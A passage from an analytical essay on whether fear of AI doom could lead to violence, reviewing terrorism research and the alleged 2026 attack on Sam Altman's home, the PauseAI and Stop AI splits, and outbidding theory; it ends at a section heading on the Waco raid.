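Snook and colleagues also tried to make people see the world as more meaningful, using a ten-day photography exercise. The exercise reduced violent intentions among Republicans who endorsed the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In a later experiment with the general public, it again reduced violent intentions but did not make people see the world as more meaningful, so it may have worked for some other reason.

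Snook and colleagues suggest that having few sources of meaning can contribute to extremism, which fits Kruglanski's account. When little else matters to a person, a single cause can become so important that they would die for it.

### Is saving humanity a sacred value?

The usual test of whether people hold something sacred is whether they would refuse money to give it up. Few people would accept money to let humanity die, so nearly everyone holds human survival sacred by this test, which makes it useless for picking out dangerous believers. A better test would ask about something people disagree on, such as whether anyone should ever be allowed to build superintelligence. Some opponents would say no whatever the benefits, while others would accept a 1% risk of extinction in return for cures for most diseases, a trade that someone with a sacred value would refuse to consider.

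If the results from Israel and the Palestinian territories also apply to disputes over AI, promises that AI will make everyone rich could anger the absolutists further. A company might calm them more than such promises would by giving up something it cares about, such as a planned model. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Many people who fear AI state probabilities and weigh consequences, so they don't fit the description of devoted actors. This is only partly reassuring, because a calculation that includes billions of lives can seem to justify almost anything. Sacred values can also restrain violence. Someone who holds that killing is always wrong won't be persuaded by the number of lives at stake, and Atran counts Gandhi and Martin Luther King among those whose sacred values served peace.

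People who feel threatened may also stop considering whether violence would benefit them. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* reports that young Israeli Jews' support for violence had more to do with justice and meaning than with whether it would improve their situation. A survey of 18,128 people found that in 56 of 58 countries, violence in defence of one's own side appealed to more people than violence to gain power (University of Copenhagen, 2026). Both findings concern conflict between groups of people, but someone who attacked an AI company to save humanity would probably also see the attack as defence.

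People can feel fused with humanity as a whole, according to *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*. Such fusion should make hostility toward AI engineers harder, because they are human too, unless a believer comes to see them as traitors. Belief in AI doom supplies only one of the four factors associated with extreme violence, the perceived threat. Norms that condone violence are largely missing, since nearly all the prominent people who worry about extinction condemn violence.

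### Certain of what?

A person can be nearly sure of catastrophe without being sure that a particular act would prevent it. Suppose a woman puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 90%. She thinks an attack on a laboratory would have a 5% chance of delaying AI long enough to lower the risk to 80%, and a 20% chance of discrediting the campaign for safety laws and raising the risk to 95%. Otherwise it would change nothing.

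The possible delay lowers the risk by half a percentage point on average (5% of 10 points), and the possible backlash raises it by one point (20% of 5 points). By her own figures, the attack would increase the chance of extinction from 90% to 90.5%. The numbers are invented, and nobody could estimate the real ones with confidence, but the example shows that a person can be very pessimistic about AI and have no reason to think violence would help. Even if the sum had come out the other way, the usual moral limits on force would still rule out the attack.

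Certainty about the remedy is therefore probably more worrying than certainty about the catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% but is sure that killing one executive would prevent it seems more dangerous than someone who puts it at 95% but has no idea what would work. This is an inference, because researchers do not appear to have measured the two kinds of certainty separately among people who fear AI.

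### Does the AI safety worldview reinforce itself?

Some critics within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, think its AI safety community has become too sure of its outlook. They say the field attracts people who already find the danger vivid. These people rise to senior positions, choose the research topics and award the grants, and newcomers pick up their views. According to the critics, members may disagree about exactly when superintelligence will arrive or how it would take over, but they seldom question whether it is coming soon, and some members dismiss outsiders' doubts as ignorance, bad reasoning or wickedness.

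Part of this is almost certainly true, because most fields attract people who think their subject is important. Cancer researchers also worry about cancer more than most people do, and cancer kills millions of people a year. If a field attracts people who are already worried, that is a reason to give their agreement less weight, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Others who work on AI safety reply that the criticism doesn't fit the wider field, where many people describe catastrophe as likely enough to work on, but not almost certain. They also say that their colleagues worry about war, pandemics, inequality and climate change, which would mean that AI has not crowded out their other concerns. The critics have accepted that their description applies only to the part of the field within effective altruism, and even there it rests on personal impressions.

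The community does change its views in response to evidence, at least on timing, as Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland's revised forecasts show. But people can revise a date many times without reconsidering the outlook behind it, so the revisions answer only part of the criticism.

Researchers could test it by asking newcomers to estimate extinction risk when they join the field and again a few years later. If the estimates start high and stay about the same, the field mainly attracts people who are already worried. If the estimates rise, the newcomers may be adopting their colleagues' views or learning about a real danger, and the researchers would have to find out what changed their minds.

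The critics also advise people in AI safety to have more of a life outside the movement. Kruglanski's model gives a reason to agree, however large the risk from AI is. People with friends, interests and responsibilities elsewhere have other ways to feel that they matter, and more to lose by turning to violence.

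## What leads a lone believer to attack?

Lone actors often have few close ties, and they have no leader to urge them to violence or restrain them. Researchers have therefore studied their lives in the months before they attacked.

### The 119 cases

In 2014 Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert published the study that most later work builds on. They used news reports, court records and other public sources to trace the lives of 119 people who had carried out or planned attacks in the United States and Europe since 1990. Most acted alone, though the researchers also included isolated pairs and some people who had help from a larger group. About 43% took their ideas from al-Qaeda or similar movements and 34% from the far right. Another 18% acted for a single cause, such as stopping abortion or animal testing.

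The attackers studied had no common profile. Nearly all were men, but their ages ranged from 15 to 69. About 40% were unemployed, 41% had a criminal conviction and 32% had a history of mental illness. The sources described 53% as socially isolated. Many had spent time with a wider movement before acting alone. Few attacked on impulse, and most had told somebody about their grievance or plans.

People acting for a single cause are the closest match to someone who attacks over AI. They were more likely than the rest to be married and to have a criminal conviction or a history of mental illness, and less likely to be socially isolated. But there were only about 21 of them, so a few unusual cases could have produced these differences.

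The percentages also depend on what journalists reported. After an attack, they ask neighbours whether the attacker was a loner, and neighbours who barely knew him will probably say yes. Gill and his colleagues also had no comparison group of people who held the same views but did not attack. In a later study, Caitlin Clemmow, Noémie Bouhana and Gill sorted 125 lone actors into four rough types. Mental illness and other vulnerabilities stood out in one type, and recent stress in another. Four types are more realistic than a single profile, but they make the findings harder to apply to any one person.

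### How a private crisis joins a public cause

Joseph Stack, a software engineer, attacked a federal tax office in Austin, Texas, in 2010, killing one employee and himself. He had fought the tax authority for years and said it had cost him his savings. In a note he posted online that morning, he presented his losses as one example of how the government and big companies treat ordinary people. Mark Hamm and Ramón Spaaij, who studied 98 American lone actors from 1940 to 2013, found this mix of personal and political grievance common.

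A public cause can lead a person to see a private failure as an injustice that somebody else committed. It also gives the person an audience, since strangers may admire an attack on a hated institution but not one on a former boss.

Someone who loses a job, a partner or a home has less to protect and fewer routines to fill the day, which can remove whatever was holding them back from attacking. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko call this "unfreezing". If the person is also isolated, nobody may notice the change.

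This account is plausible, but it is easy to find a loss in anyone's past. The US Secret Service studied 41 school attackers and found that 98% had suffered a major loss beforehand, or felt they had. Its definition of loss included break-ups and falls in status, which most teenagers go through.

Some lone actors had no personal grievance. In 1878 Vera Zasulich shot the governor of St Petersburg because he had ordered the flogging of a political prisoner she had never met. McCauley and Moskalenko distinguish people like her, whose sympathy for others makes them feel they must act, from lone actors who are disconnected from other people and often mentally disordered. Someone who attacked to save humanity could belong to either group or both.

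### Mental illness among lone and group attackers

In 2015 Emily Corner and Gill compared the same 119 lone actors with 119 members of terrorist groups. They found a history of mental illness in 38 of the lone actors (32%) and four of the group members (3%). The odds of such a history were 13.5 times as high for lone actors (38 to 81, compared with 4 to 115).

That ratio depends as much on who belongs to groups as on who acts alone. Nearly half of American adults meet the criteria for some mental disorder during their lives, so 3% is remarkably low. Terrorist groups have good reason to turn away recruits who seem unstable, since one unreliable member can get everyone arrested. A person whom the groups reject, or who can't work with others, may then act alone. Reporters also investigate the mental health of a lone attacker more thoroughly than that of one member of a large cell.

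In 2016, Corner, Gill and Oliver Mason examined specific diagnoses among 153 lone actors. About 8.5% had schizophrenia, compared with roughly 1% of the general population. Depression was not unusually common.

Even an excess that large is a very poor guide to the danger from any one person with schizophrenia. In a hypothetical country of 100 million adults, a million have the illness, and nine of the country's 100 lone attackers are among them. The other 999,991 people with schizophrenia attacked nobody. The risk is about one in 110,000 for people with the illness and about one in 1.1 million for everyone else, a tenfold difference.

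Part of the higher risk may also come from alcohol or drug misuse rather than the illness itself. In 2009, Seena Fazel and colleagues reviewed research on violence in general and found that people with psychosis (losing touch with reality, for example by hearing voices or holding delusions) had about twice the usual odds of being violent. For those who also misused alcohol or drugs, the odds were about nine times the usual level.

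Kiran Sarma, Sarah Carthy and Katie Cox pooled the available studies in 2022 and found no sign that terrorists as a whole have more mental health problems than other people. They estimated that about 17% of terrorists had been diagnosed with a mental disorder at some point.

In "A False Dichotomy?", Corner and Gill found that mentally ill lone actors planned and prepared much as other lone actors did. They chose the title because people tend to assume that an attacker must be either ill or committed to a cause. Ted Kaczynski spent years of careful work on his bombing campaign and manifesto, yet a court-appointed psychiatrist gave him a provisional diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia. He rejected the diagnosis and refused to let his lawyers argue that he was ill.

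Mental illness and ideology can affect each other. A frightening idea may appeal to someone whose illness already makes the world seem threatening, and it may give them a target that the illness did not. Constant worry about a catastrophe could also disrupt a vulnerable person's sleep and make an illness worse.

### Daniel Moreno-Gama before April 2026

Daniel Moreno-Gama, from Spring, Texas, is accused of attacking Sam Altman's home. He told Longview Investigations, which makes a podcast about AI, how he came to fear the technology. Before his teens he was watching the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro on YouTube and arguing with strangers in the comments. He later became a fan of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Then he found videos of people warning about AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Connor Leahy. He thought their arguments made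 sense and that their opponents mostly had no good answer.

He joined PauseAI's public chat server in about April 2024. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), his 34 messages there contained no explicit call to violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He took part in no events or campaigns. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is routine after a ban, but stopped when the group realized investigators might need them.

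On the server of Stop AI, a separate campaign group, he used the name Butlerian Jihad, after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. He asked there, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that, according to Stop AI, he stopped posting after being told yes. The Longview journalists noticed the question, and when one of them asked what he meant, he replied that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who was charged with murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson.

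They interviewed him in late January 2026, when he was 19, working part-time and taking community college classes. When they asked whether people should stop human extinction by any means necessary, he paused for a long time and said "no comment". When they asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because "one person is not really gonna do that much of a dent". He said he disagreed with what Mangione had allegedly done, but found it interesting that "a lot of people were able to excuse it". He also doubted that many people would commit such violence.

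His objection to killing Altman was practical. He did not say that it would be wrong, at least in the answers that Longview published.

A blog in his name also carried posts about human extinction. Dee's *It's Too Late, Techno-pessimists* quotes one that the writer calls "a eulogy for humanity". Reporters asked the FBI about the account three days after the attack, and it said it still had work to do on that material, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*.

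### The alleged attack and the charges

The main official account is *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Villalobos (2026). At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, Moreno-Gama allegedly threw a firebomb at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff reported that he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt at either place.

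Villalobos says he was carrying more incendiary devices and a document in three parts. The first, "Your Last Warning", bore his name and stated that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman. It listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. He allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he must "lead by example". The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter for Altman to read if he survived, which called his survival "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself". He had apparently emailed a similar document that day to people at his former college.

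If the document is genuine, it answers the objection he had raised in January. One attacker may not have much effect, but one who inspires others might. That would also explain his interest in how many people had excused Mangione.

News reports give different numbers of charges. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists 11 state charges. Eight concern the house: two of attempted murder, one of arson, one of attempted arson and four relating to the device. The other three concern the headquarters: attempted arson of an occupied building, attempted criminal threats and possession of flammable material. Reports that give eight seem to leave out these three. Two federal charges, one for attempted destruction of property and one for an unregistered weapon, bring the total to 13.

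The attempted murder charges concern Altman and a security guard, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The defendant also faces federal charges, which carry five to 20 years in prison for the attempted destruction of property and up to ten for the weapon. Federal prosecutors said they would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials, according to the US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

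He pleaded not guilty to all the state charges on 5 May. At a bail hearing later that month, Judge Kenneth Wine ordered that he stay in jail until trial.

News emerged in June that police were looking for a possible accomplice. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes records that the *San Francisco Chronicle* obtained. On 8 April, an unidentified young woman phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout for him. He spent that night in Redding, in the far north of California, and returned to the hotel the next day. The authorities have not explained the trip. The call is not evidence that the woman knew of any plan, and no report appears to have identified her or announced a second arrest.

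In July the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. News organizations do not appear to have reported what happened there. No court is known to have ruled on the charges, so they should be read as allegations.

### Psychosis or a mission?

His public defender, Diamond Ward, described him as a young man with a history of autism and mental illness who was in an acute crisis, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. At the bail hearing, Ward said he had been a normal 20-year-old with a pizzeria job and no criminal history until his mental health declined. He had sought treatment for problems including psychosis, begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and received more than one diagnosis. His parents also said that his mental health problems were recent and that he had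 never harmed anyone. His lawyers have called the case vandalism and say prosecutors have overcharged it because the alleged victim is a billionaire.

The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said in April that there was no evidence the defendant had mental health problems and that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be". Another prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, told the bail hearing that he had planned for weeks, obtaining a gun and driving from Texas, and that only luck had prevented deaths. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that Trevisan also accused the defence of withholding most of a doctor's report. The defence replied that it did not have to hand over more yet. Wine accepted that the defendant might be seriously ill but thought him a danger to the public either way.

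By July the court had heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces ordinary prosecution with treatment. His lawyers were not asking for it at that point, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Ward said he had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment.

The two accounts conflict less than the lawyers suggest. Corner and Gill's results show that weeks of planning do not rule out psychosis. A diagnosis, in turn, would not prove that he did not mean to kill. The legal question is narrower than the psychological one. Attempted murder requires an intention to kill, and California lets a defendant use evidence of mental disorder to dispute that he actually formed one.

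The timing is also inconclusive. He wrote about "Luigi-ing" executives before he saw a psychiatrist, but this doesn't show that the idea came before the illness, because psychosis often goes untreated for a long time. In an American study of 404 people having a first episode, half had been ill for more than 74 weeks before they got proper treatment. The Longview interviewer thought him "earnest" and "cogent" in January, but a journalist's impression from a remote interview is not a diagnosis, and his condition could have changed by April.

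Autism is a developmental condition, not a mental illness, and it does not involve losing touch with reality. Corner, Gill and Mason found it in five of their 153 lone actors (3.3%) and thought this high. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that about 2% of American adults are autistic, which would be about three people in a group that size. A difference of two people is no reason to think autistic people are dangerous.

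### How well does the case fit the research?

The table compares the 119 lone actors with what the two sides and the journalists have said about Moreno-Gama.

| Feature | The 119 lone actors | Moreno-Gama |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 33 on average | 20 |
| Work | 40% unemployed | Pizzeria job, according to his lawyer |
| Criminal record | 41% had a conviction | None, according to his lawyer |
| Mental illness | 32% had a history | More than one diagnosis, according to his lawyer |
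| Isolation | 53% socially isolated | Unclear |
| Contact with a movement | Common | Posted on two public servers, held no role |
| Planning | Rarely impulsive | Weeks, according to prosecutors |

His case best matches the research in how he allegedly prepared and in his loose contact with a movement. He could read what members of PauseAI and Stop AI wrote, but he sent fewer than two messages a month, so he probably did not make many friends there. PauseAI argues that peaceful groups protect people like him from despair. That fits the finding that nonviolent Muslim radicals were more likely than terrorists to have joined protests. But PauseAI has an obvious interest in the claim, and he had a peaceful outlet for two years and used it little.

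Isolation is harder to judge. His lawyers describe a supportive family and church, and his mother moved to be near him after his arrest. The lawyers were arguing for bail, so they had reason to stress those ties. The prosecution replied that the ties had not stopped him. Nobody has said publicly how much time he spent with other people in early 2026, or whether any of them knew what he was thinking about.

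No personal grievance like Stack's has emerged so far either. The court papers contain no sign that AI had taken a job from him or that OpenAI had wronged him. He may have suffered some other loss, since he was taking college classes in January and in April the FBI called the college his former one. But nobody has explained why he left, and students often leave community colleges. His own explanation in January was fear for everyone, a motive closer to Zasulich's than to Stack's. If his lawyers are right about the psychosis, he also resembles the disordered type.

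Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, said that "doomers" should look at what they had helped to incite. Moreno-Gama, by his own account, got his fear of AI from well-known advocates of AI safety. But the videos he watched also reached a great many people who have attacked nobody, and Yudkowsky condemned the attack. The videos may have been necessary for this crime, if Moreno-Gama committed it, without making violence likely in anyone else who watched them.

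If a court convicts him, his case will show that a person with an AI doom belief has tried to kill for it. It will not show how often that happens, or whether he would have found another cause had he never heard of AI. The set of 119 lone actors includes only people who were convicted or died in the attempt, so by its rules he does not yet count as one.

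## Do splits and rivalry within a movement lead to violence?

Many of the lone actors Paul Gill and his colleagues studied had spent time in a wider movement before they attacked. Members of a movement quarrel over tactics, and those who want to go further than the rest often end up in a smaller group or alone. Researchers have described three ways this can lead to violence: outbidding, the departure of militants, and encapsulation. A single split can involve all three, so they are easy to confuse.

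### Three routes from a quarrel to violence

Outbidding happens when rival groups use more extreme acts to compete for support within the same cause. In 2006 the political scientists Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter listed it as one of five main strategies of terrorism. They argued that it works when people are unsure which group would fight for them. An attack takes resources and is risky, so it suggests that the attackers mean what they say. The attackers mainly want to impress their own side, and the effect on the enemy matters little to them.

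Mia Bloom developed the idea in *Dying to Kill* (2005), a study of suicide attacks. Palestinian support for such attacks rose from as low as 24% in the late 1990s to about 85% in October 2001, after the peace process collapsed. Secular groups then adopted the tactic, which Islamist groups had already been using. *The Effect of Competition on Terrorist Group Operations* (Nemeth, 2013) summarizes Bloom's argument as being that rivalry leads to more violence only where the public accepts violence and the government's conduct seems to justify it.

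Della Porta's research on Italy points to a different process. When a movement declines or its leaders moderate, most members quit activism or move into ordinary politics, while the most militant carry on or leave to form their own group. The resulting group can be more militant even if nobody's views have changed. Suppose 20 of a movement's 1,000 members favour violence. If 900 of the others leave, the share who favour it rises from 2% to 20%. If the 20 leave together instead, everyone in their new group favours violence. Something like this happened when the Italian far-left group Lotta Continua dissolved in 1976. Some of its former members helped to found Prima Linea, which killed more than a dozen people.

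Encapsulation occurs when a group cuts its members off from outside ties and sources of correction. Someone in a large movement who proposes an attack will probably have friends who call the idea mad. Once those friends have gone, nobody objects, and the others may take silence for agreement. Encapsulation can therefore change people's views, unlike the departure of militants, which only changes a group's membership. It can also happen without a rival or an audience, as it did in Aum Shinrikyo's communes.

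### From Students for a Democratic Society to the Weather Underground

Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) was the largest radical student organization in the United States in the 1960s. It grew rapidly during the Vietnam War and had perhaps 100,000 members by late 1968. By then Progressive Labor, a disciplined Maoist party, was gaining control of many chapters. The national leaders responded by forming their own revolutionary faction, and each side claimed to be more truly revolutionary than the other.

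At the SDS convention in June 1969, the national leaders walked out and then declared Progressive Labor expelled. Their own faction soon split too, and the part that took over the national office called itself Weatherman.

Weatherman called for thousands of young people to come to Chicago that October and fight the police. A few hundred came and smashed windows and cars, and police made more than 250 arrests. Fred Hampton, a leader of the Black Panthers in Illinois, publicly condemned the plan, although the Panthers' approval was what Weatherman wanted most.

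If Weatherman had only been competing for support, we would expect it to have changed course at this point. Its leaders instead decided that most white Americans were too comfortable to rebel. Members lived in collectives, where they gave up their possessions, broke up couples and criticized one another for hours over signs of doubt or cowardice, and many who objected left.

Early in 1970 the remaining members closed the SDS national office and went into hiding. They later became known as the Weather Underground. On 6 March a bomb that some of them were making exploded, destroying a house in New York and killing three members. They had planned to use the bomb at a dance on an army base.

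Outbidding helps explain the contest over who was more revolutionary, but it doesn't explain the bomb, because Progressive Labor condemned the street fighting and never tried to match it. Weatherman's militants had separated themselves from an anti-war movement that was still growing. In November 1969, a month after the fighting in Chicago, hundreds of thousands of people marched peacefully in Washington, and the biggest student strike came the following May.

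Encapsulation fits the months between October and March best. But much of the evidence comes from former members' memoirs, and people who once planned to kill have a reason to blame group pressure. The members were also reacting to the war and to the police killing of Hampton that December.

The other factions went through the same split, but most of their members turned to organizing workers or building small communist parties, not to bombing. A split can't be enough to cause violence if only one of the resulting groups becomes violent.

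The Weather Underground also became less deadly while it was still in hiding. After the explosion its leaders decided not to kill people, and they expelled John Jacobs, who had argued for lethal attacks. The group bombed about two dozen more targets, including the US Capitol, usually after phoning in a warning, and nobody is known to have died in those bombings. But in 1981, after the group had broken up, a few former members took part in an armed robbery in which three people were killed.

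### Does rivalry between armed groups increase terrorism?

If outbidding is common, countries with more rival armed groups should have more terrorism. Michael Findley and Joseph Young tested this in 2012 with data on attacks from 1970 to 2004. They found little support for the prediction, even for suicide attacks, which Bloom had set out to explain.

Nemeth studied individual groups instead of whole countries. His data cover 27,586 domestic attacks by 361 organizations, and his main analysis covers 1970 to 1997. He assumed that a group competes only with others of its own kind (nationalist, religious, left-wing or right-wing). To measure competition, he squared each group's share of the attacks, added up the squares and divided 1 by the total. The score is 2 when two groups each commit half the attacks, but only about 1.2 when one commits 90% and the other 10%, because the smaller group is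 hardly a rival.

An increase in competition roughly equal to one extra rival was associated with about seven fewer attacks per group each year. Nemeth suggests that groups with a shared goal may each leave the work and risk to the others. The reduction was slightly smaller in countries where violence seemed more acceptable, as Bloom would expect, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nationalist and religious groups responded to competition with more attacks, and left-wing groups with fewer. In the abstract, Nemeth says the results support outbidding, which somewhat overstates them.

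Another problem is that the measure uses attacks to calculate each group's share, so one very violent group makes its field look uncompetitive. Nemeth used the previous year's competition score to predict attacks, but that only partly solves the problem, since violent groups tend to stay violent.

Conrad and Spaniel (2021), in *The Evidence*, examined every country from 1970 to 2015 and found that countries where more militant groups were active had more violence overall. This is compatible with Nemeth's result because, as Modern War Institute's *The Terrorists' Marketplace* explains, a new group adds more attacks than the existing groups cut. For example, suppose three groups carry out ten attacks each, for a total of 30. If a fourth group appears and each group then carries out eight, every older group is less violent but the total rises to 32. The correlation between countries could also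 arise because a brutal war produces both more groups and more attacks.

Conrad and Greene argue that competition may change the kind of violence more than the amount. It can even reward restraint. *Restrained Insurgents* gives the example of Peru's Túpac Amaru Revolutionary Movement, which tried to distinguish itself from the much bloodier Shining Path with less violent but highly symbolic attacks. In *Violent Competition and Terrorist Restraint*, Polo and Welsh (2024) describe the record of outbidding theory as mixed, with only limited support.

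The most detailed test covers the rivalry that inspired Bloom's theory. In *Tug of War*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2025) combined monthly records of attacks by Hamas and Fatah from 1994 to 2018 with surveys of Palestinian opinion. They built a mathematical model in which each group weighs the downsides of an attack against the popularity it might gain, and used it to estimate how violent each would have been if it expected no violence from the other. Competition from Hamas made Fatah 34% more violent. But between 1994 and 2001, when Fatah was far more popular, competition made Hamas about 4% less violent. A group that is far behind may decide that trying to catch up isn't worth the effort.

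Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco conclude that the theory of outbidding is consistent with rivalry raising violence, lowering it or making no difference. The negative results therefore don't refute the theory, but nobody can use it to predict how a new rivalry will affect violence without knowing a great deal about the two groups.

### Why protest groups are different

Almost all this research concerns organizations that already use violence. *Introducing ViNSAR* (Conrad et al., 2023), for instance, presents data on rivalries among nearly 500 terrorist organizations, rebel groups and pro-government militias. Such data can help explain why a group that kills starts to kill more, but can't show why a group that blocks doorways would start killing.

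Protest groups also depend on different supporters. Hamas and Fatah competed for the support of a population that, at times, mostly approved of attacks. A small protest group competes for volunteers, donations and press coverage, and would probably lose all three if it used violence. Duffy reports that some people online cheered the alleged attack on Sam Altman's home, but anonymous posters can't offer a group much beyond approval.

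Rival protest groups can show commitment through sacrifice instead of violence. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 2 December 2026. Pho sees a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates attach to the danger and their openness to drastic measures. A hunger strike is drastic and can be deadly, but it endangers the striker rather than other people.

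### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. It lobbies politicians and holds legal demonstrations, and it forbids its volunteers to break the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through the group and, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), shared an interest in civil resistance, which PauseAI did not allow. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organization PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she "kicked them out" over this.

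The two men founded Stop AI in 2024. Its members repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. In February 2025 they chained the doors shut. A jury convicted one member, Wynd Kaufmyn, of offences including trespass in June 2026, and she went to jail that August at age 69, as Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reports. Her lawbreaking makes her a radical on McCauley and Moskalenko's action pyramid, though she isn't accused of hurting anyone.

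Other activists have used similar tactics. In August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police removed them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

The split between PauseAI and Stop AI looks more like the departure of militants than like outbidding. People who wanted to use civil disobedience left PauseAI, which would not break the law, and PauseAI did not become more disruptive in response. Stop AI's stated policy was nonviolence.

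Some of the founders' language was harder to reconcile with that policy. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longstanding critic of the movement, quotes a 2024 post by Reichstadter. He wrote that if people treated AI developers in proportion to the danger they pose, many of the developers would be shot. In a podcast the same year, Kirchner said that "your criminal record doesn't matter" if everyone will soon be dead. This reasoning makes prison less of a deterrent for people who believe the end is near, though Kirchner was using it to defend sit-ins.

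### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

In October 2025 Stop AI's members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner's warnings of death. Hall later said he thought the change had made Kirchner feel betrayed.

In the third week of November, Kirchner allegedly assaulted Hall for refusing him access to the group's money. Stop AI said that Kirchner also renounced nonviolence, and that Hall feared he might get a weapon and use it against people at AI companies. The group kept him from the money, told the police and expelled him. Members met him later that day and said he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge his actions publicly.

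They were last in touch with him on the evening of 20 November. The next morning they found his West Oakland home unlocked and his phone and laptop inside, but he was gone. He was due in court that day in a case about the OpenAI blockades, and when he did not appear, the judge issued a warrant for his arrest.

Stop AI warned the security teams of the major AI companies and made a public statement. It said it knew of no specific threat, but callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". OpenAI told its staff to stay inside and take off their badges when they left.

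Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, according to Goldman. Nobody appears to have reported finding him since, and no attack has been linked to him. No court has ruled on the alleged assault or threats. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025. According to Duffy, the group said it did so because they had made provocative statements about violence.

This case fits della Porta's account in one respect, since Kirchner allegedly gave up on nonviolence just as his group was becoming more moderate. It fits the idea of encapsulation badly. At one point Stop AI had only about four full-time members and 15 part-time volunteers, and its members believed that AI would probably kill everyone, but closeness and shared fear were not enough to silence objections. One colleague refused to give Kirchner money, and others called the police. City Journal, which is critical of the movement, credited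 the group with raising the alarm.

A much more violent group also came out of a split among people who worry about AI. The Zizians, followers of the blogger Ziz LaSota, broke with the rationalist community, a network centred on the San Francisco Bay Area that is devoted to better reasoning and has long discussed the dangers of AI. The authorities have linked people around the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. Those allegedly attacked included a landlord, an associate's parents and a US border agent, none of whom built AI, and the group had other preoccupations, such as radical veganism. The case is therefore weak evidence that fear of AI motivated the violence.

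### Should a movement expel its militants?

If a group keeps a member who advocates violence, that member might use the group's money or contacts, persuade others, or lead newcomers to think that the group approves. Expelling the member reduces all of these risks and makes the group's rule against violence clear. It also helps the public distinguish peaceful campaigners from attackers, which matters to a movement that needs votes.

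But expulsion may also cut militants off from the people best placed to change their minds. Kirchner lost his place in PauseAI and then in Stop AI, which he had helped to found. If a cause has become someone's whole life, losing it can mean losing friends, status and daily routine at once. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's later leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do", but members lose that outlet when the group expels them.

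Stop AI expelled Kirchner after the alleged assault and threats, so the expulsion can't have caused them, though it may have contributed to his disappearance. The Weather Underground expelled John Jacobs, and he is not known to have attacked anyone afterward. He lived quietly in Canada under another name until he died in 1997.

Two cases can't settle the question, and a larger study would be hard to interpret because groups expel the people who alarm them most. Expelled members might therefore commit more violence than others even if expulsion made each of them less dangerous. Researchers would need to compare people who had made similar threats, only some of whom were expelled.

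Groups have choices besides keeping a militant or cutting him off. They can explain the rules before anyone breaks them, as anti-nuclear groups did through nonviolence training. They can also take away a person's role and access to money while someone he trusts stays in touch. Stop AI did some of this by meeting Kirchner after the alleged assault and keeping in contact for as long as it could. He still disappeared, but because of this contact his former colleagues noticed by the next morning and could warn the people he had allegedly threatened.

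## When do confrontations with the authorities turn deadly?

Police who expect violence prepare for it, and a group they are watching may take the preparations as proof that an attack is coming. Suppose a religious group buys rifles because it fears a raid. The police hear about them and send an armed team instead of two officers with a warrant. Members see the armed team approaching and reach for the rifles. A fight can start this way even if neither side wants one, because each has reason to think the other does.

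Apocalyptic belief can make this spiral worse. If a leader has taught that the forces of evil will surround the faithful shortly before God saves them, a siege makes him look like a true prophet. Wessinger argues that persecution strengthened the Branch Davidians' faith in David Koresh in this way, though the pressure was meant to wear them down.

### The raid near Waco

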